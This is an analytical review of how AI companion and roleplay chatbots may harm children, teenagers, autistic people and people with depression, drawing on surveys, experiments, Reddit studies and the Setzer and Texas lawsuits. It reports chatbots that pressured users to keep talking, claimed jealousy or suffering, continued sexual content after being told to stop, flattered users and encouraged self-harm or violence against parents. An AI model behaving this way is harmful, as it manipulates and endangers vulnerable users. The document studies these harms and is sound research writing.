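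Discomfort can come from anything between a clumsy joke and a threat, so the Australian questions are more useful here. Of the children who had used any chatbot, 4% said it had been mean to them or called them names, and 4% said it had suggested that doing something harmful to themselves was okay. More of them, 8%, said it had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 3% said it had claimed to be jealous of their friends or family. About one in seven had felt sad, upset or hurt because of a chatbot.

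Herbert and colleagues found that these bad interactions were about as common among users aged 10 as among users aged 17, though more teenagers than younger children use chatbots. The survey included no adults for comparison. Among teenagers, there was a bigger difference by sexual orientation. Of those who were gay, bisexual, otherwise sexually diverse or still working out their sexuality, 31% had had such an interaction, compared with 16% of straight teenagers. The 31% figure comes from only 86 young people, but it suggests that an age limit treats users with quite different exposure alike.

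Teenagers may be worse off than younger children after a harmful exchange because they are less likely to tell someone about it. Among Australian children whom a chatbot had made to feel bad, 59% of teenagers had told a real person about it at least sometimes, compared with 73% of those aged 10 to 12. Only 43% of parents whose children had used a companion knew they had. In the United States, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had met something they felt wasn't okay or wasn't meant for their age, and that only a third of those had told a trusted adult. A sixteen-year-old may keep quiet about a character that turned nasty because he doesn't want his parents to know about the roleplay.

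These surveys rely on what young people were willing to report, and the Australian one recruited them through their parents from an online panel. The results also become outdated quickly. Robb notes in a later presentation that Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after the American survey. Australia's rules on harmful material from AI services took effect on 9 March 2026, a few days after the Australian survey closed.

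### A warm chatbot and a plain one

Sensitivity to acceptance is hard to study in a survey because few teenagers will write that they want a chatbot to like them. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied it by asking what kind of chatbot young adolescents prefer. They recruited 284 American parent-child pairs online, with children aged 11 to 15, and had everyone read two short transcripts.

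In both transcripts, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages them to bring it up. In one, which the researchers call relational, the chatbot talks like a friend, saying it cares, is proud of the student and will always be there to listen. In the other, which they call transparent, it mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students find helpful. The transcripts were 175 and 179 words long, and people read them in random order. Afterwards, the adolescents chose a chatbot for themselves and the parents chose one for their child.

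| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Nearly one in ten adolescents (27) wanted neither. Parents were more cautious than their children, but more than half still chose the friendly chatbot.

The adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer than the transparent one (3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and as more human-like, likeable and trustworthy. It also scored higher for helpfulness (4.3, compared with 3.9). That gap was wider than the one for trust, although only the gap for trust was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues report that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, which would mean that a company could remove much of the closeness without making the chatbot less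 helpful, but the helpfulness scores make that conclusion shaky.

The researchers then compared the adolescents by which chatbot they preferred, using scales on which the average young person scores about 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 compared with 51.9). They were also more anxious (51.3 compared with 44.9) and more stressed (55.8 compared with 51.6), and they had poorer friendships than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups, but parents supplied those ratings and may have missed a low mood that their child was hiding.

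Adolescents who preferred the warm, relational chatbot style were about as anxious as the average young person, so this preference isn't evidence that warm chatbots attract troubled children. The group that differed from average was the small one that preferred the transparent style, only about 35 adolescents, who were calmer. Preferred style accounted for only around 5% of the variation in anxiety or in family relationships, so it is a weak indicator of how a child is doing.

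The pattern for relationships and anxiety held when Kim and colleagues accounted for diagnoses of depression, anxiety or autism. This gives the state view modest support, since how things were going at home and how anxious a child felt mattered in a way that diagnoses didn't explain. Boys rated the relational chatbot somewhat higher than girls did on every measure, and younger adolescents trusted it slightly more than older ones.

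The study's participants, though, only read someone else's conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot wasn't playing a character, and everything it said was kind. The study measured preferences and impressions, not harm. Anxious children may seek out warm chatbots, or time spent with warm chatbots may make children more anxious, and the study can't show which came first. The same uncertainty applies to Common Sense Media's finding that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never.

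The study points to a plausible first step towards harm. Roleplay characters nearly always speak in the relational style, because a ship's captain who kept mentioning that AI has no feelings would spoil the roleplay. If that style makes a character feel close, and closeness makes the character's later cruelty hurt more, then adolescents with few other people to turn to would be at greater risk. To test whether closeness has this effect, researchers could let adolescents and adults chat with a friendly character for a week and then have it turn them down in some small way, such as by picking another player for its crew. They would need to explain the deception straight afterwards.

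### What teenagers write about their companions

Users' own accounts show what closeness looks like after months rather than minutes. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse. A language model then picked out posts that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written, using clues such as exams or parents' rules. This produced 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which software sorted into topics and two of the researchers read and interpreted.

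Many of the posts describe users who are attached to a chatbot even though they know what it is. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the user knew wasn't real. Another woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Several described characters that acted upset when the users said they were going away for a while.

Other posts describe harmful lines that users did not ask for. Some users set up a character as a parent, and it turned the relationship sexual. One user told a character to stop, and it replied that it would carry on. Another said mid-roleplay that they were under age, and the sexual language continued. These posts matter for susceptibility as well as exposure, because a teenager may have little experience of real relationships to compare with the character's behaviour, whereas an adult who has been in a decent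 relationship knows how a partner should respond to "no".

A few posts suggest that even someone who understands fiction perfectly well can fail to keep it separate from real life. One user sometimes remembered an event and couldn't tell whether it had happened in life or in a chat. Adults also forget where they learned things, but forgetting the source of a fact about tooth brushing matters much less than being unsure whether a friend really said something cruel.

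Users also described benefits, often from the same features. Some found it easier to put their panic into a scene than to explain it to anyone. One tried different pronouns in a chat before using them with people, and another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt.

None of this shows how common such experiences are. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment and distress, so they were bound to find them, and people who enjoy roleplay without problems have little reason to post about it. Nobody checked the users' ages. In a trial on 1,000 posts, the model was right about roughly 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Above all, the researchers didn't compare teenagers with adults. Adults have described much the same guilt and grief over Replika and Soulmate, so the posts can't show that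 adolescents feel them more strongly.

The surveys suggest that AI companions displace friendships for only a small minority of users. In the United States, 6% of teenage users spent more time with AI companions than with friends, and 7% of British users said AI was replacing some of their friendships. A quarter of the British users thought AI was helping them make more friends.

### Copying what characters do

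Teenagers also take behaviour from characters into their own lives. Robb and Mann were told by 39% of American users that they had used social skills practised with a companion in real situations, most often ways of starting a conversation. Some of the Reddit users had noticed their personality becoming more like those of the characters they played, and one was uncomfortable with how far this had gone. Green and Brock found that students were no easier to influence when they read a story as one of its characters, but the students read this way only once.

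The most serious worry is that a vulnerable young person will copy a suicide. The best-known modern dispute concerns *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a schoolgirl who takes her own life and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Netflix released it at the end of March 2017, and Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues compared US suicide rates after the release with the rates expected from previous years and the time of year. In April 2017 the rate among people aged 10 to 17 was about 29% higher than expected, and the researchers estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. They found no such rise among adults.

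If the series caused this rise, that would be strong evidence for the group view, since the same story was available to everyone and only the young were affected. However, the clear rise was among boys, whereas we would expect it among girls if viewers were copying the heroine.

Daniel Romer of the University of Pennsylvania reanalysed the figures in 2020. Adolescent suicide had been rising for years, and months with high rates tend to follow one another. After he accounted for both, the rise among boys in April was no larger than the one in March, before the series came out. He found a small rise among girls in April that could equally reflect imitation or chance.

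Netflix was already advertising the series in March, but this is a weak defense of the original finding because a trailer should have less effect than thirteen episodes. Romer's analysis doesn't show that the series was harmless either. Monthly totals don't show who watched it, and a few extra deaths would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Imitation remains possible, but the dispute provides no reliable estimate of its size.

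A similar effect from AI roleplay would be even harder to detect. Netflix released one story to everyone on the same day, so researchers knew which month to examine. AI roleplay produces millions of different stories at different times, so any deaths it contributed to would be spread over years.

Impulsiveness would make any of this more dangerous. Two people may be equally hurt by the same line, but one feels better by morning while the other does something drastic that night. Impulsiveness therefore affects the severity of harm more than susceptibility to it. Vasan's argument about the developing prefrontal cortex makes it a reasonable worry for teenagers, but none of the surveys or experiments on AI companions described so far measured how quickly young people act on what a character says.

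### The death of Sewell Setzer

The teenager who died after talking with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot was Sewell Setzer III, Megan Garcia's son. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounted his story in its May 2025 order, in which Judge Conway declined to hold that chatbot output is speech. The account comes from Garcia's complaint and is not a finding by the court.

According to the complaint, Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app was then rated suitable for children 12 and over. He talked to a teacher character and one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He used invented names. The conversations became romantic and, with another character, sexual. In one exchange, he said he lived in a cruel world where he was meaningless, and the Daenerys character asked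 him to stay faithful to her.

Within a couple of months, his parents saw him withdraw to his bedroom and leave the basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character and couldn't go a day without her. His schoolwork got worse, and his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

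In February 2024 his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and told the character he would come home to her. The character's reply asked him to come as soon as possible. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

The last exchange shows how a line can fit a story and be disastrous outside it. In the story, a queen was asking her absent lover to return, as the persona called for. But Sewell had already told the character that he felt meaningless, and a person who remembered that would have asked what he meant.

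This account gives some support to each of the four views. He was 14, so an effective age gate would have kept him out. Supporters of going by present state can point out that he changed visibly over several months, but the people who noticed didn't know about the chats, and the company that had the chats didn't know about changes in his life such as those involving the basketball team. Garcia told the Senate that her son had been "easy to parent", and he was diagnosed only after he had become heavily involved with the app. People who focus on the design can cite the complaint's claim that many characters insisted they were real people. Someone who wants to leave fiction to its users might reply that he had serious troubles that the story didn't create. The complaint doesn't establish whether he ever believed that Daenerys was real, but he may have been harmed even if he didn't.

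If the transcripts are accurate, the case shows that a distressed fourteen-year-old could have this conversation on a popular app, and that no safeguard stopped it. That is enough to justify better safeguards. The case can't show that he would have lived if he hadn't used the app. He may have turned to the Daenerys character because he was already unhappy, talking to it may have made him unhappier, or both.

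Collecting more such stories wouldn't show whether an app raises the risk of suicide. Suppose that a million teenagers use an app, and that 50 of them would die by suicide in a year without it. If the app raises the risk by a fifth, 60 die. All 60 families might find painful conversations on the phone, but nothing in any single conversation would show which ten teenagers would otherwise have lived. If the app had no effect, 50 families might still find such conversations. These figures are invented, but the same difficulty arises with real ones.

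The parties in Sewell's case agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test the evidence. The agreement included Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The other families' lawsuits came from Colorado, New York and Texas, as AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports. The settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

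Researchers could learn more by comparing adolescents who came to serious harm with users of the same app who were the same age and similarly distressed, to see whether the first group had received more messages encouraging harm. They would need the conversations, which companies hold, and medical histories, which companies generally don't have.

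## Autistic people: pretence, literal reading and trust

Autistic people's reputation for taking words literally conflates several abilities: starting a pretend game, recognising that someone else is pretending, understanding irony and figures of speech, and judging whether a speaker deserves trust. If they took roleplay literally, they would be at risk because they would believe the character. But a user might have no wish to invent a pirate captain, know that the captain is pretend, miss one of his jokes, and still do what he tells her.

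Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and usually involves focused interests or repetitive behaviour. Autistic people differ widely. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (De Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that followed autistic people from childhood and found that 35% to 46% spoke very little as adults. Most autism research leaves out people with significant intellectual disability, so its findings mostly describe fluent speakers and may not apply to other autistic people.

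### Starting a pretend game

Children usually begin to pretend between 18 and 24 months, for example by using a banana as a telephone. Many autistic children pretend less. González-Sala, Gómez-Marí and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Play among Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, reviewed 22 studies of young children and found that the gap was widest when adults left the children to play freely. In one study, autistic children pretended as much as other children when they were copying an adult, and less only when nobody showed them what to do. In another, autistic children performed about as many pretend acts as the other children, although fewer of the autistic children pretended at all.

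Slower language development could explain some of the gap, since language and pretend play tend to develop together. Only 11 of the 22 studies compared children of the same verbal age, but González-Sala and colleagues conclude that the gap remains even when verbal age is the same.

The copying result suggests that some autistic children can pretend but seldom start. *Predictors and Moderators of Spontaneous Pretend Play in Children* (Kang, Klein and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction, and cites studies in which autistic people predicted what would happen next in a pretend scene as well as others did. It also suggests that interest matters, because a child who has handled the same toy car for months may be readier to find a new use for it. In the paper's own study, children who were more interested in the toys more often used one object as if it were another. But only six of the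 40 children met the threshold for autism, so this is weak evidence about autistic children.

In AI roleplay, the software usually sets the scene and speaks first, and it always has a next line. This is roughly the help that closed the gap in the copying study, so a person who rarely invents a pretend game might still play along happily in one. How much someone pretended as a toddler also doesn't show whether, as an adult, they believe what a roleplay character says.

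### Recognising that someone is pretending

Mazza, Pino and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Differences in Attribution of Mental States to Other People*, tested how well people understand other people's pretending. They gave 13 very short stories to 44 autistic young adults, 63 psychology students and 59 young adults with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, who had come for treatment after a first episode of psychosis. In one, a girl uses a banana as a telephone, and in another, a boy plays a pirate. Others involve lies, jokes and persuasion.

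After each story, a psychologist asked whether what the character said was true, or a similar question to check understanding, and then asked why the character said it. In the table, the first figure is the share of people who got the first question right. The second is the share of those people whose explanation the researchers marked as wrong.

| Story | Students | Autistic people | People with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders |
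|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending, first story | 83%, 0% | 93%, 29% | 88%, 56% |
| Pretending, second story | 95%, 2% | 93%, 17% | 88%, 40% |
| An ironic joke | 90%, 2% | 100%, 5% | 75%, 41% |
| A lie | 98%, 2% | 100%, 23% | 88%, 31% |
| A white lie | 100%, 2% | 100%, 34% | 86%, 31% |
| Persuasion | 92%, 9% | 100%, 25% | 64%, 42% |

The autistic participants followed the pretend stories about as well as the students did. The first question matters most for quarantine, because a person who knows that Philip isn't a pirate has kept the game apart from the world. They had more trouble with the explanations, but the marking was strict. Mazza and colleagues list "In fantasy everything is possible" and "Philip says it just for fun" among the autistic participants' wrong answers, though someone who gives the second answer clearly hasn't mistaken Philip for a pirate.

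The participants with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders erred differently, tending to see bad intentions in the pretending. One called the girl with the banana a liar. In a roleplay, such a person might suspect a friendly character of plotting against them, and an agreeable chatbot could then reinforce the suspicion, as in the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. A safety test that scored people only on whether they "understand pretence" would not distinguish between the two groups, although one may need only a clear label and the other could need a character that doesn't encourage suspicion.

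Mazza and colleagues suspect that some students were careless because the stories looked easy, which would make the autistic participants look better by comparison than they were. They also excluded people with cognitive impairment. Each story had only one sensible reading, and a psychologist asked about it in a quiet room. A long late-night conversation with an AI can be read in many ways, and nobody asks the user how they understood it.

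### Irony and figures of speech

Many autistic adults report trouble with language that isn't meant literally. De Marchena and colleagues give the example of "spill the beans". In the research they review, autistic adults do at least as well as other people on structured tasks such as learning new words, but worse at understanding implied meanings. They say difficulty with context remains after researchers account for general language ability, but they also call verbal ability a key predictor of who understands metaphors.

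De Marchena and colleagues found that 46% of autistic adults fluent enough to answer questions about themselves screened positive for developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with language. If researchers compare a group like that with people who have no such difficulty, they will probably find a gap in understanding metaphors, and may wrongly attribute to autism what comes from the language difficulty. Matching the two groups for verbal ability should shrink the gap, and could remove it.

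Mazza and colleagues excluded people with language disorders and mostly found no gap between autistic participants and students. All 44 autistic participants followed the story about sarcasm, compared with 89% of the students. In another story, a man looks at a big dog and calls it an elephant. None of the autistic participants who followed it gave a wrong explanation, although 79% talked about the dog's size and only 21% about the joke. Mentioning only the size is a less complete answer, but these participants did not think there was an elephant. The researchers did not measure language skill, so they couldn't check whether the groups were equal.

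Autistic people also invent their own metaphors. *Shutdowns Are Like You're Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death* (2025) examined how 50 autistic adults described shutdowns, which are spells of severe stress when a person may be unable to speak, move or think. Paris, Lodestone and colleagues counted 98 figurative expressions, many of them about computers freezing or crashing. This makes "autistic people are literal" a poor summary, though some may still struggle to decode someone else's metaphor in the middle of a conversation, which is harder than inventing one at their own pace.

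One autistic person quoted by de Marchena and colleagues had memorised so many idioms that they could "instantly translate them". Memorising idioms would work less well with a language model playing a poetic sea captain, because the model can invent new figures of speech.

Missing a metaphor does little damage in most roleplay, because the lines that raise most concern are plainly worded. Understanding irony doesn't protect a reader from "You're a coward" or "Throw out those tablets." One exception is a knight who says of a rival, "Make him pay in blood." A reader who takes this old-fashioned phrase for revenge as an instruction receives a much worse message than the knight's writer may have intended.

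### Judging whether to trust a speaker

When a companion says it misses the user, she has to decide whether this is flattery. The stories about lies are the closest to this situation. Every autistic participant saw that the lies and white lies were untrue, but many could not say why the character had told them. For one white lie, 34% of the autistic participants gave a wrong explanation, compared with 2% of the students.

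Readers of a story learn what really happened, but people in a conversation have to work it out, and one of their best clues is that the speaker has a reason to deceive them. Someone who doesn't readily see why a person would tell a kind lie may have less reason to doubt a kind chatbot. This is an inference from a test about other people's lies, and detecting a lie during a conversation could depend on quite different skills.

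The persuasion story is even closer to what companions do. A woman who can't find homes for her kittens talks about drowning them, apparently so that somebody will take one. All of the autistic participants followed the story, but a quarter gave a wrong explanation for what she said. A companion that says "When you close the app I lie here in the dark" is using the same kind of persuasion, but presents itself as the one who would suffer.

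Verrette and Bentley (2025), in *Advertising to the spectrum*, compared how 83 autistic and 79 non-autistic people reacted to high-pressure sales messages, such as ones that exaggerate or create false urgency. The autistic participants were less likely to recognise the messages as advertising, but more likely to feel anxious and stressed. This suggests that sales pressure can distress people even when they don't recognise it. An app that sends notifications in a lonely character's voice might have a similar effect.

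People often do what someone asks even when they don't believe that person, to end an argument or because refusing feels rude. An autistic user who sees through a character's excuse might still stay up another hour because the character asked her to. Tests of whether people understand lies would miss this, so researchers studying harm should record both what people believe and what they do.

### What autistic adults say about roleplay

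Research on children's play mostly records what adults can observe. Pritchard-Rowe, de Lemos and colleagues (2024) instead asked 22 autistic adults in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 57, how they experienced play for *Diversity in Autistic Play*. Imaginary play came up in 20 of the interviews. Some participants preferred to avoid it, but many described roleplay. One man, whom the researchers call Andrew, played *Dungeons & Dragons* and most enjoyed the story, which he called "theatre of the mind". Another participant had a medieval persona in a historical re-enactment group.

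A participant called Brianna said that lining things up probably didn't look imaginative, but that there was a "whole thing going on in my brain". An observer counting pretend acts would have recorded none. It is impossible to say how often this happens, but some of the gap in free play may be pretending that observers can't see.

Many participants preferred pretend games based on real life. Lauren liked to play teachers because she could imitate people she knew. This preference could matter in AI roleplay, since children seem to apply more from realistic stories to real life than from fantastical ones. However, the researchers report no case of an unkind remark carrying over from pretend play into real life.

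Playing with other people could also be tiring. Nathan enjoyed it more than playing alone, but afterwards he often went over how he had come across. Lauren got on best with non-autistic people who understood her and let her have things her way. An AI character is an extreme case of such a partner, because it never tires or asks to choose the game. This helps people who find company exhausting, but it also means they have no friend there who might say the game has gone far enough.

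Sixteen of the 22 described becoming so absorbed that they lost track of time. They found this relaxing, but some also missed sleep or meals. A chatbot conversation has no natural stopping point, so similar absorption could expose users to more harmful statements, perhaps more of them late at night.

The participants were mostly white and highly educated, and mainly used speech to communicate. Their accounts show that an autistic person can be a skilled and enthusiastic roleplayer, but not how common roleplay is among autistic people. A rule that kept autistic users out of AI roleplay would take something valuable from people like Andrew.

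### Attachment without confusion

A person can feel sorry for a worn-out teddy bear without believing that it can suffer. Attributing feelings to objects in this way doesn't require a literal reading, and people who do it readily might become attached to an AI character while understanding it correctly. Dohnány and colleagues tentatively suggest that people with autistic traits may be more inclined to see chatbots as human-like. If so, the harm would come through this kind of attachment.

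Attachment theory offers one explanation of how these statements could cause harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions appeal to two systems in people, one that seeks comfort when they are upset and one that makes them look after others. A character that says it is lonely appeals to the caregiving system. The paper is about people in general, but if it is right, such a line may hurt the kindest users most, regardless of how well they understand irony.

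Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* describes Elías López, a 34-year-old data analyst who learned at 30 that he was autistic. He worked nights, rarely spoke to colleagues, and used an app called Paradot to practise conversation, including how to tell people about his autism. He said this gave him confidence with colleagues and friends. He sometimes felt attracted to the characters, but the feeling soon faded because their replies were predictable. He also disliked how the characters "say 'yes' to everything".

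López understood the software well, and he was protected by a predictability typical of older chatbots. A better model might have sustained the illusion for longer.

His job was harder because Paradot's own website advertised the app's characters as having "own emotions, and own consciousness". When a character says this, it may be part of the story, but the website is outside the story. A user who believed the website would be reading an advertisement as people ordinarily do, and the company would be at fault.

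Experts who spoke to Scientific American worried more about isolation than about confusion. Catherine Lord, a psychologist who specialises in autism, said that companions could deepen isolation if people use them without a trained therapist's guidance, and that there was little real evidence that they benefit autistic users. *Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users* considers the same hopes and risks in light of theories of loneliness. It adds that designers may build in assumptions about what loneliness is and how people ought to communicate. An app built on such assumptions could treat someone who is happy alone as lonely.

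### What happens when autistic people use AI

STaPLab, a research group at Brigham Young University, tested whether a chatbot can change autistic people's minds, and describes the experiment in *Understanding How Autistic Young Adults Experience AI-Based Manipulation*. Participants ranked some consumer products by how much they liked them. After some unrelated questions, they saw a conversation in which a celebrity chatbot expressed the opposite preferences, then ranked the products again.

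In this experiment, autistic young adults with substantial support needs changed their rankings more often than people from the general population or autistic young adults without such needs. A safeguard that treated all autistic users alike would not account for this difference between the two autistic groups.

The experiment could show that a persona's opinions carry more weight with some autistic users than with others, but it has two limits as evidence about roleplay. Some people give different rankings the second time for no particular reason, perhaps because the task is confusing, so the result is convincing only if their preferences moved towards the chatbot's by more than this would explain. Also, changing one's mind about a brand of headphones because a famous character prefers another does no harm.

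The same group stresses a different kind of literal reading. In its earlier work, some autistic young adults took "Facebook Friends" to mean actual friends, and a few therefore gave private information or money to unsafe people. Theirs was a reasonable reading of the company's chosen word. Companion apps use many such words. A button marked "Your girlfriend" or a notice that a character "remembers you" appears outside the story, so the user can't rely on the pretence to recognise that it isn't quite true. Plainer labels would help without anyone first having to find out which users are autistic.

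For *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, which left 3,984. The lead researcher then sorted what self-identified autistic users said about ChatGPT's benefits and risks.

Many of the benefits came from not having to manage another person's feelings. Users asked ChatGPT to soften blunt emails or work out what a colleague meant. One who felt overwhelmed at a public swimming pool typed a request for help and got it. Another pasted in messages to find out whether somebody was manipulating them. That could be very useful when the messages come from a colleague, but it is less useful when they come from an AI character, because the user would be asking one chatbot to judge another, perhaps one that runs on the same model.

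Ma and colleagues report that ChatGPT's tendency to agree can reinforce delusional thinking, and they suggest that users who read literally may treat its guesses as fact. The quotations support the first point better than the second. One user warned others that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you". Another had talked it into calling itself "autism-adjacent", and evidently found this funny. These users had noticed the sycophancy. Those who hadn't would be less likely to post a warning, so we can't tell from the posts how many there are.

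Others worried that ChatGPT was replacing their own voice, and one could no longer send an email without it. Telling a chatbot about a diagnosis may also make its advice overly cautious and stereotyped, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns an assistant, and the people who wrote the posts could write fluently about themselves. None of these studies tests how autistic people respond when an AI character insults them, claims to suffer or encourages something dangerous in a roleplay. Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues had six autistic and six non-autistic adults talk with a virtual human for one to four weeks, and their study could be extended to test this. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people, including some with intellectual disability who have suitable support, and have the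 character turn down an invitation or sulk a little. They could then ask each person what they thought the behaviour meant, how it made them feel, and whether they did anything differently the next day.

### The Texas complaint

The most serious allegations about an autistic user come from the Texas lawsuit that asked a court to take Character.AI offline. *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) concerns two children, one of them an autistic boy identified as J.F., who was 17 when his mother sued. The account below is her side's.

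J.F. was 15, studying at home and doing well when he downloaded the app in about April 2023. His parents limited his screen time and didn't allow social media, but the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so their controls didn't block it. Within months he had almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and begun to have panic attacks. He also became violent when his parents restricted his phone. They took him to a psychologist and other therapists, who couldn't explain the change, and in November 2023 his mother found his chats on the app.

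In them, one character confided that it had harmed itself and that it loved him. When he told another that he planned to show his parents his own injuries, it replied that they didn't sound like people who would care. "You're right," he wrote. A character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish called him spoiled for not doing something about his parents, and another suggested that it was understandable for children to kill their parents over such treatment. But one character made him promise not to hurt himself again and told him to call a hotline first.

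None of these exchanges depends on irony or a figure of speech. The characters were invented, but they talked about J.F.'s real parents and the real limits on his phone. He could object when something was plainly wrong. When a character playing his sister made a sexual advance, he asked what it was doing, and it carried on.

The harm that the family describes looks more like misplaced trust, which the characters built by flattering him and taking his side. The complaint says that he was particularly vulnerable to this "as a minor". That passage doesn't mention autism, although Bloomberg Government's headline was *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024). Autism may have made the characters more persuasive or more welcome to him, but so might being fifteen or spending most of the day at home. A single case can't show which of these mattered, and his lawyers chose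 which messages to print.

His mother later told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), that he was living in a residential treatment centre and needed constant monitoring to keep him alive. She also said that Character.AI had pushed the family into private arbitration, relying on a contract that he had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Google, which she also sued, told reporters that user safety was a top concern, according to Michigan Public (2024).

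The January 2026 settlement covered lawsuits from Texas, so a trial will probably never test these claims. The family recovered only a fraction of the chats and said that the defendants held the rest. Dupré (2026) reported in October, in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, that Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. The missing messages might have shown whether J.F. ever believed the characters were real people, and whether his trust in them came before his distress or grew out of it.

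## People with depression: how fictional words bear on low mood

Depression is a disorder in which low mood or loss of interest lasts for weeks and disrupts ordinary life. It doesn't normally stop people from knowing what is real, although severe depression can cause delusions. If a ship's captain in an AI roleplay calls the user's character useless, a user with depression normally knows that the captain is fictional. The remark may still hurt them more than it would hurt someone else, because it matches what they already think of themselves.

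Few studies seem to directly test whether people with depression recognise fiction as reliably as others do. The case that they are vulnerable to harmful statements in roleplay rests instead on evidence about how they interpret and remember remarks about themselves, and how they react to rejection.

### How depression colours a remark

"We sail at dawn, with whoever's worth taking," the captain says. The user could take this as a joke, a challenge or a dismissal. Psychologists call the tendency to settle on the bleak reading a negative interpretation bias. In the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, people vulnerable to depression hold beliefs about their losses and failures, which can lie dormant until stress activates them. They then notice whatever fits those beliefs and recall similar occasions. The gloomier interpretation that results strengthens the beliefs.

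*A comprehensive meta-analysis of interpretation biases in depression*, by Everaert, Podina and Koster, combined 87 studies with 9,443 participants. Depression was associated with bleaker interpretations, with an effect of 0.72 standard deviations overall and 0.90 when the material was about the participants themselves. If scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen person with depression would show more of the bias than a randomly chosen person without depression about 74% of the time. Roleplay supplies plenty of self-related material, since the other characters keep talking to the user's own character.

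An open insult like "You're useless" is clearly unkind, but the user still has to decide whether it applies only to the deckhand or also to him. The studies did not test that decision. Someone who takes vague remarks personally might well decide that the insult applies to him too.

The size of the bias depends on how researchers measure it. When they asked people what they thought a remark or a scene meant, the gap was 0.88 standard deviations. When they inferred the interpretation from reaction times, startle responses or brain activity, it was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. *Cognitive and Neural Aspects of Information Processing in Major Depressive Disorder* describes a task in which people hear a word that could be "die" or "dye" and write it down. Patients with depression write more of the gloomy words, but they may just be more inclined to report a gloomy meaning. A roleplayer could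 be hurt either way, because a man who hears the joke and then tells himself that the captain was right reaches the same conclusion a few seconds later.

Checking for a diagnosis or current low mood would miss some people with the bias. Everaert and colleagues found about the same gap for people with a diagnosis (0.60), people who had recovered (0.59) and people with many symptoms but no diagnosis (0.66). According to *Examining clinical relevance of interpretation inflexibility in social contexts*, researchers have also found the bias in never-depressed daughters of mothers with depression. A person's current state could still matter, because in people who have recovered, the bias may stay dormant until something goes wrong.

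In one theory, picturing a bad interpretation does more damage than putting it into words. That would be worrying for roleplay, where people imagine scenes for hours. In the 87 studies, the gap was about the same with instructions to use mental images (0.74) as without them (0.72). But those studies measured how people interpreted things, and the theory is mostly about how they feel afterwards.

Memory is biased in the same direction, though much less. Everaert, Vrijsen and colleagues, in *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between explicit memory bias and depression*, conclude that people with depression have an emotional memory bias that outlasts the depressive episode. Across 153 studies, the bias averaged only 0.24 standard deviations. After a roleplay, a user with depression might remember slightly more of a character's insults and slightly less of the praise, but the average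 difference is too small to predict what any one user will remember.

### Rejections that everyone knew were pretend

A brain-imaging experiment led by David Hsu comes close to roleplay, because the participants knew that the rejection was not real. Seventeen people with unmedicated depression and 18 people without depression looked through hundreds of dating profiles and picked their favorites. The researchers had told them the profiles were made up and no dates would follow, according to UIC Today's *Heightened social pain in depression tied to pain perception*. In the scanner, participants then learned whether the people they had picked liked them back.

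Rejection made people with and without depression sad, but those with depression stayed sad for longer. They also released less of the brain's natural opioids, which dampen pain, in regions that regulate stress and mood. Acceptance made both groups happy, but the feeling soon faded in those with depression. The University of Michigan's Depression Center reports that only the people without depression then felt motivated to connect with others.

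In a roleplay, this would mean that the effect of an unkind line lasts while that of a kind one fades. However, thirty-five people are too few to show how large the difference is, and the setting may have encouraged some of the reaction. *Dissociable Neural Responses to Monetary and Social Gain and Loss in Women* describes a later use of the same task, in which researchers asked participants to immerse themselves and respond as if the feedback were real. Roleplayers do this without being asked, but participants given this instruction also know what the researchers hope to see.

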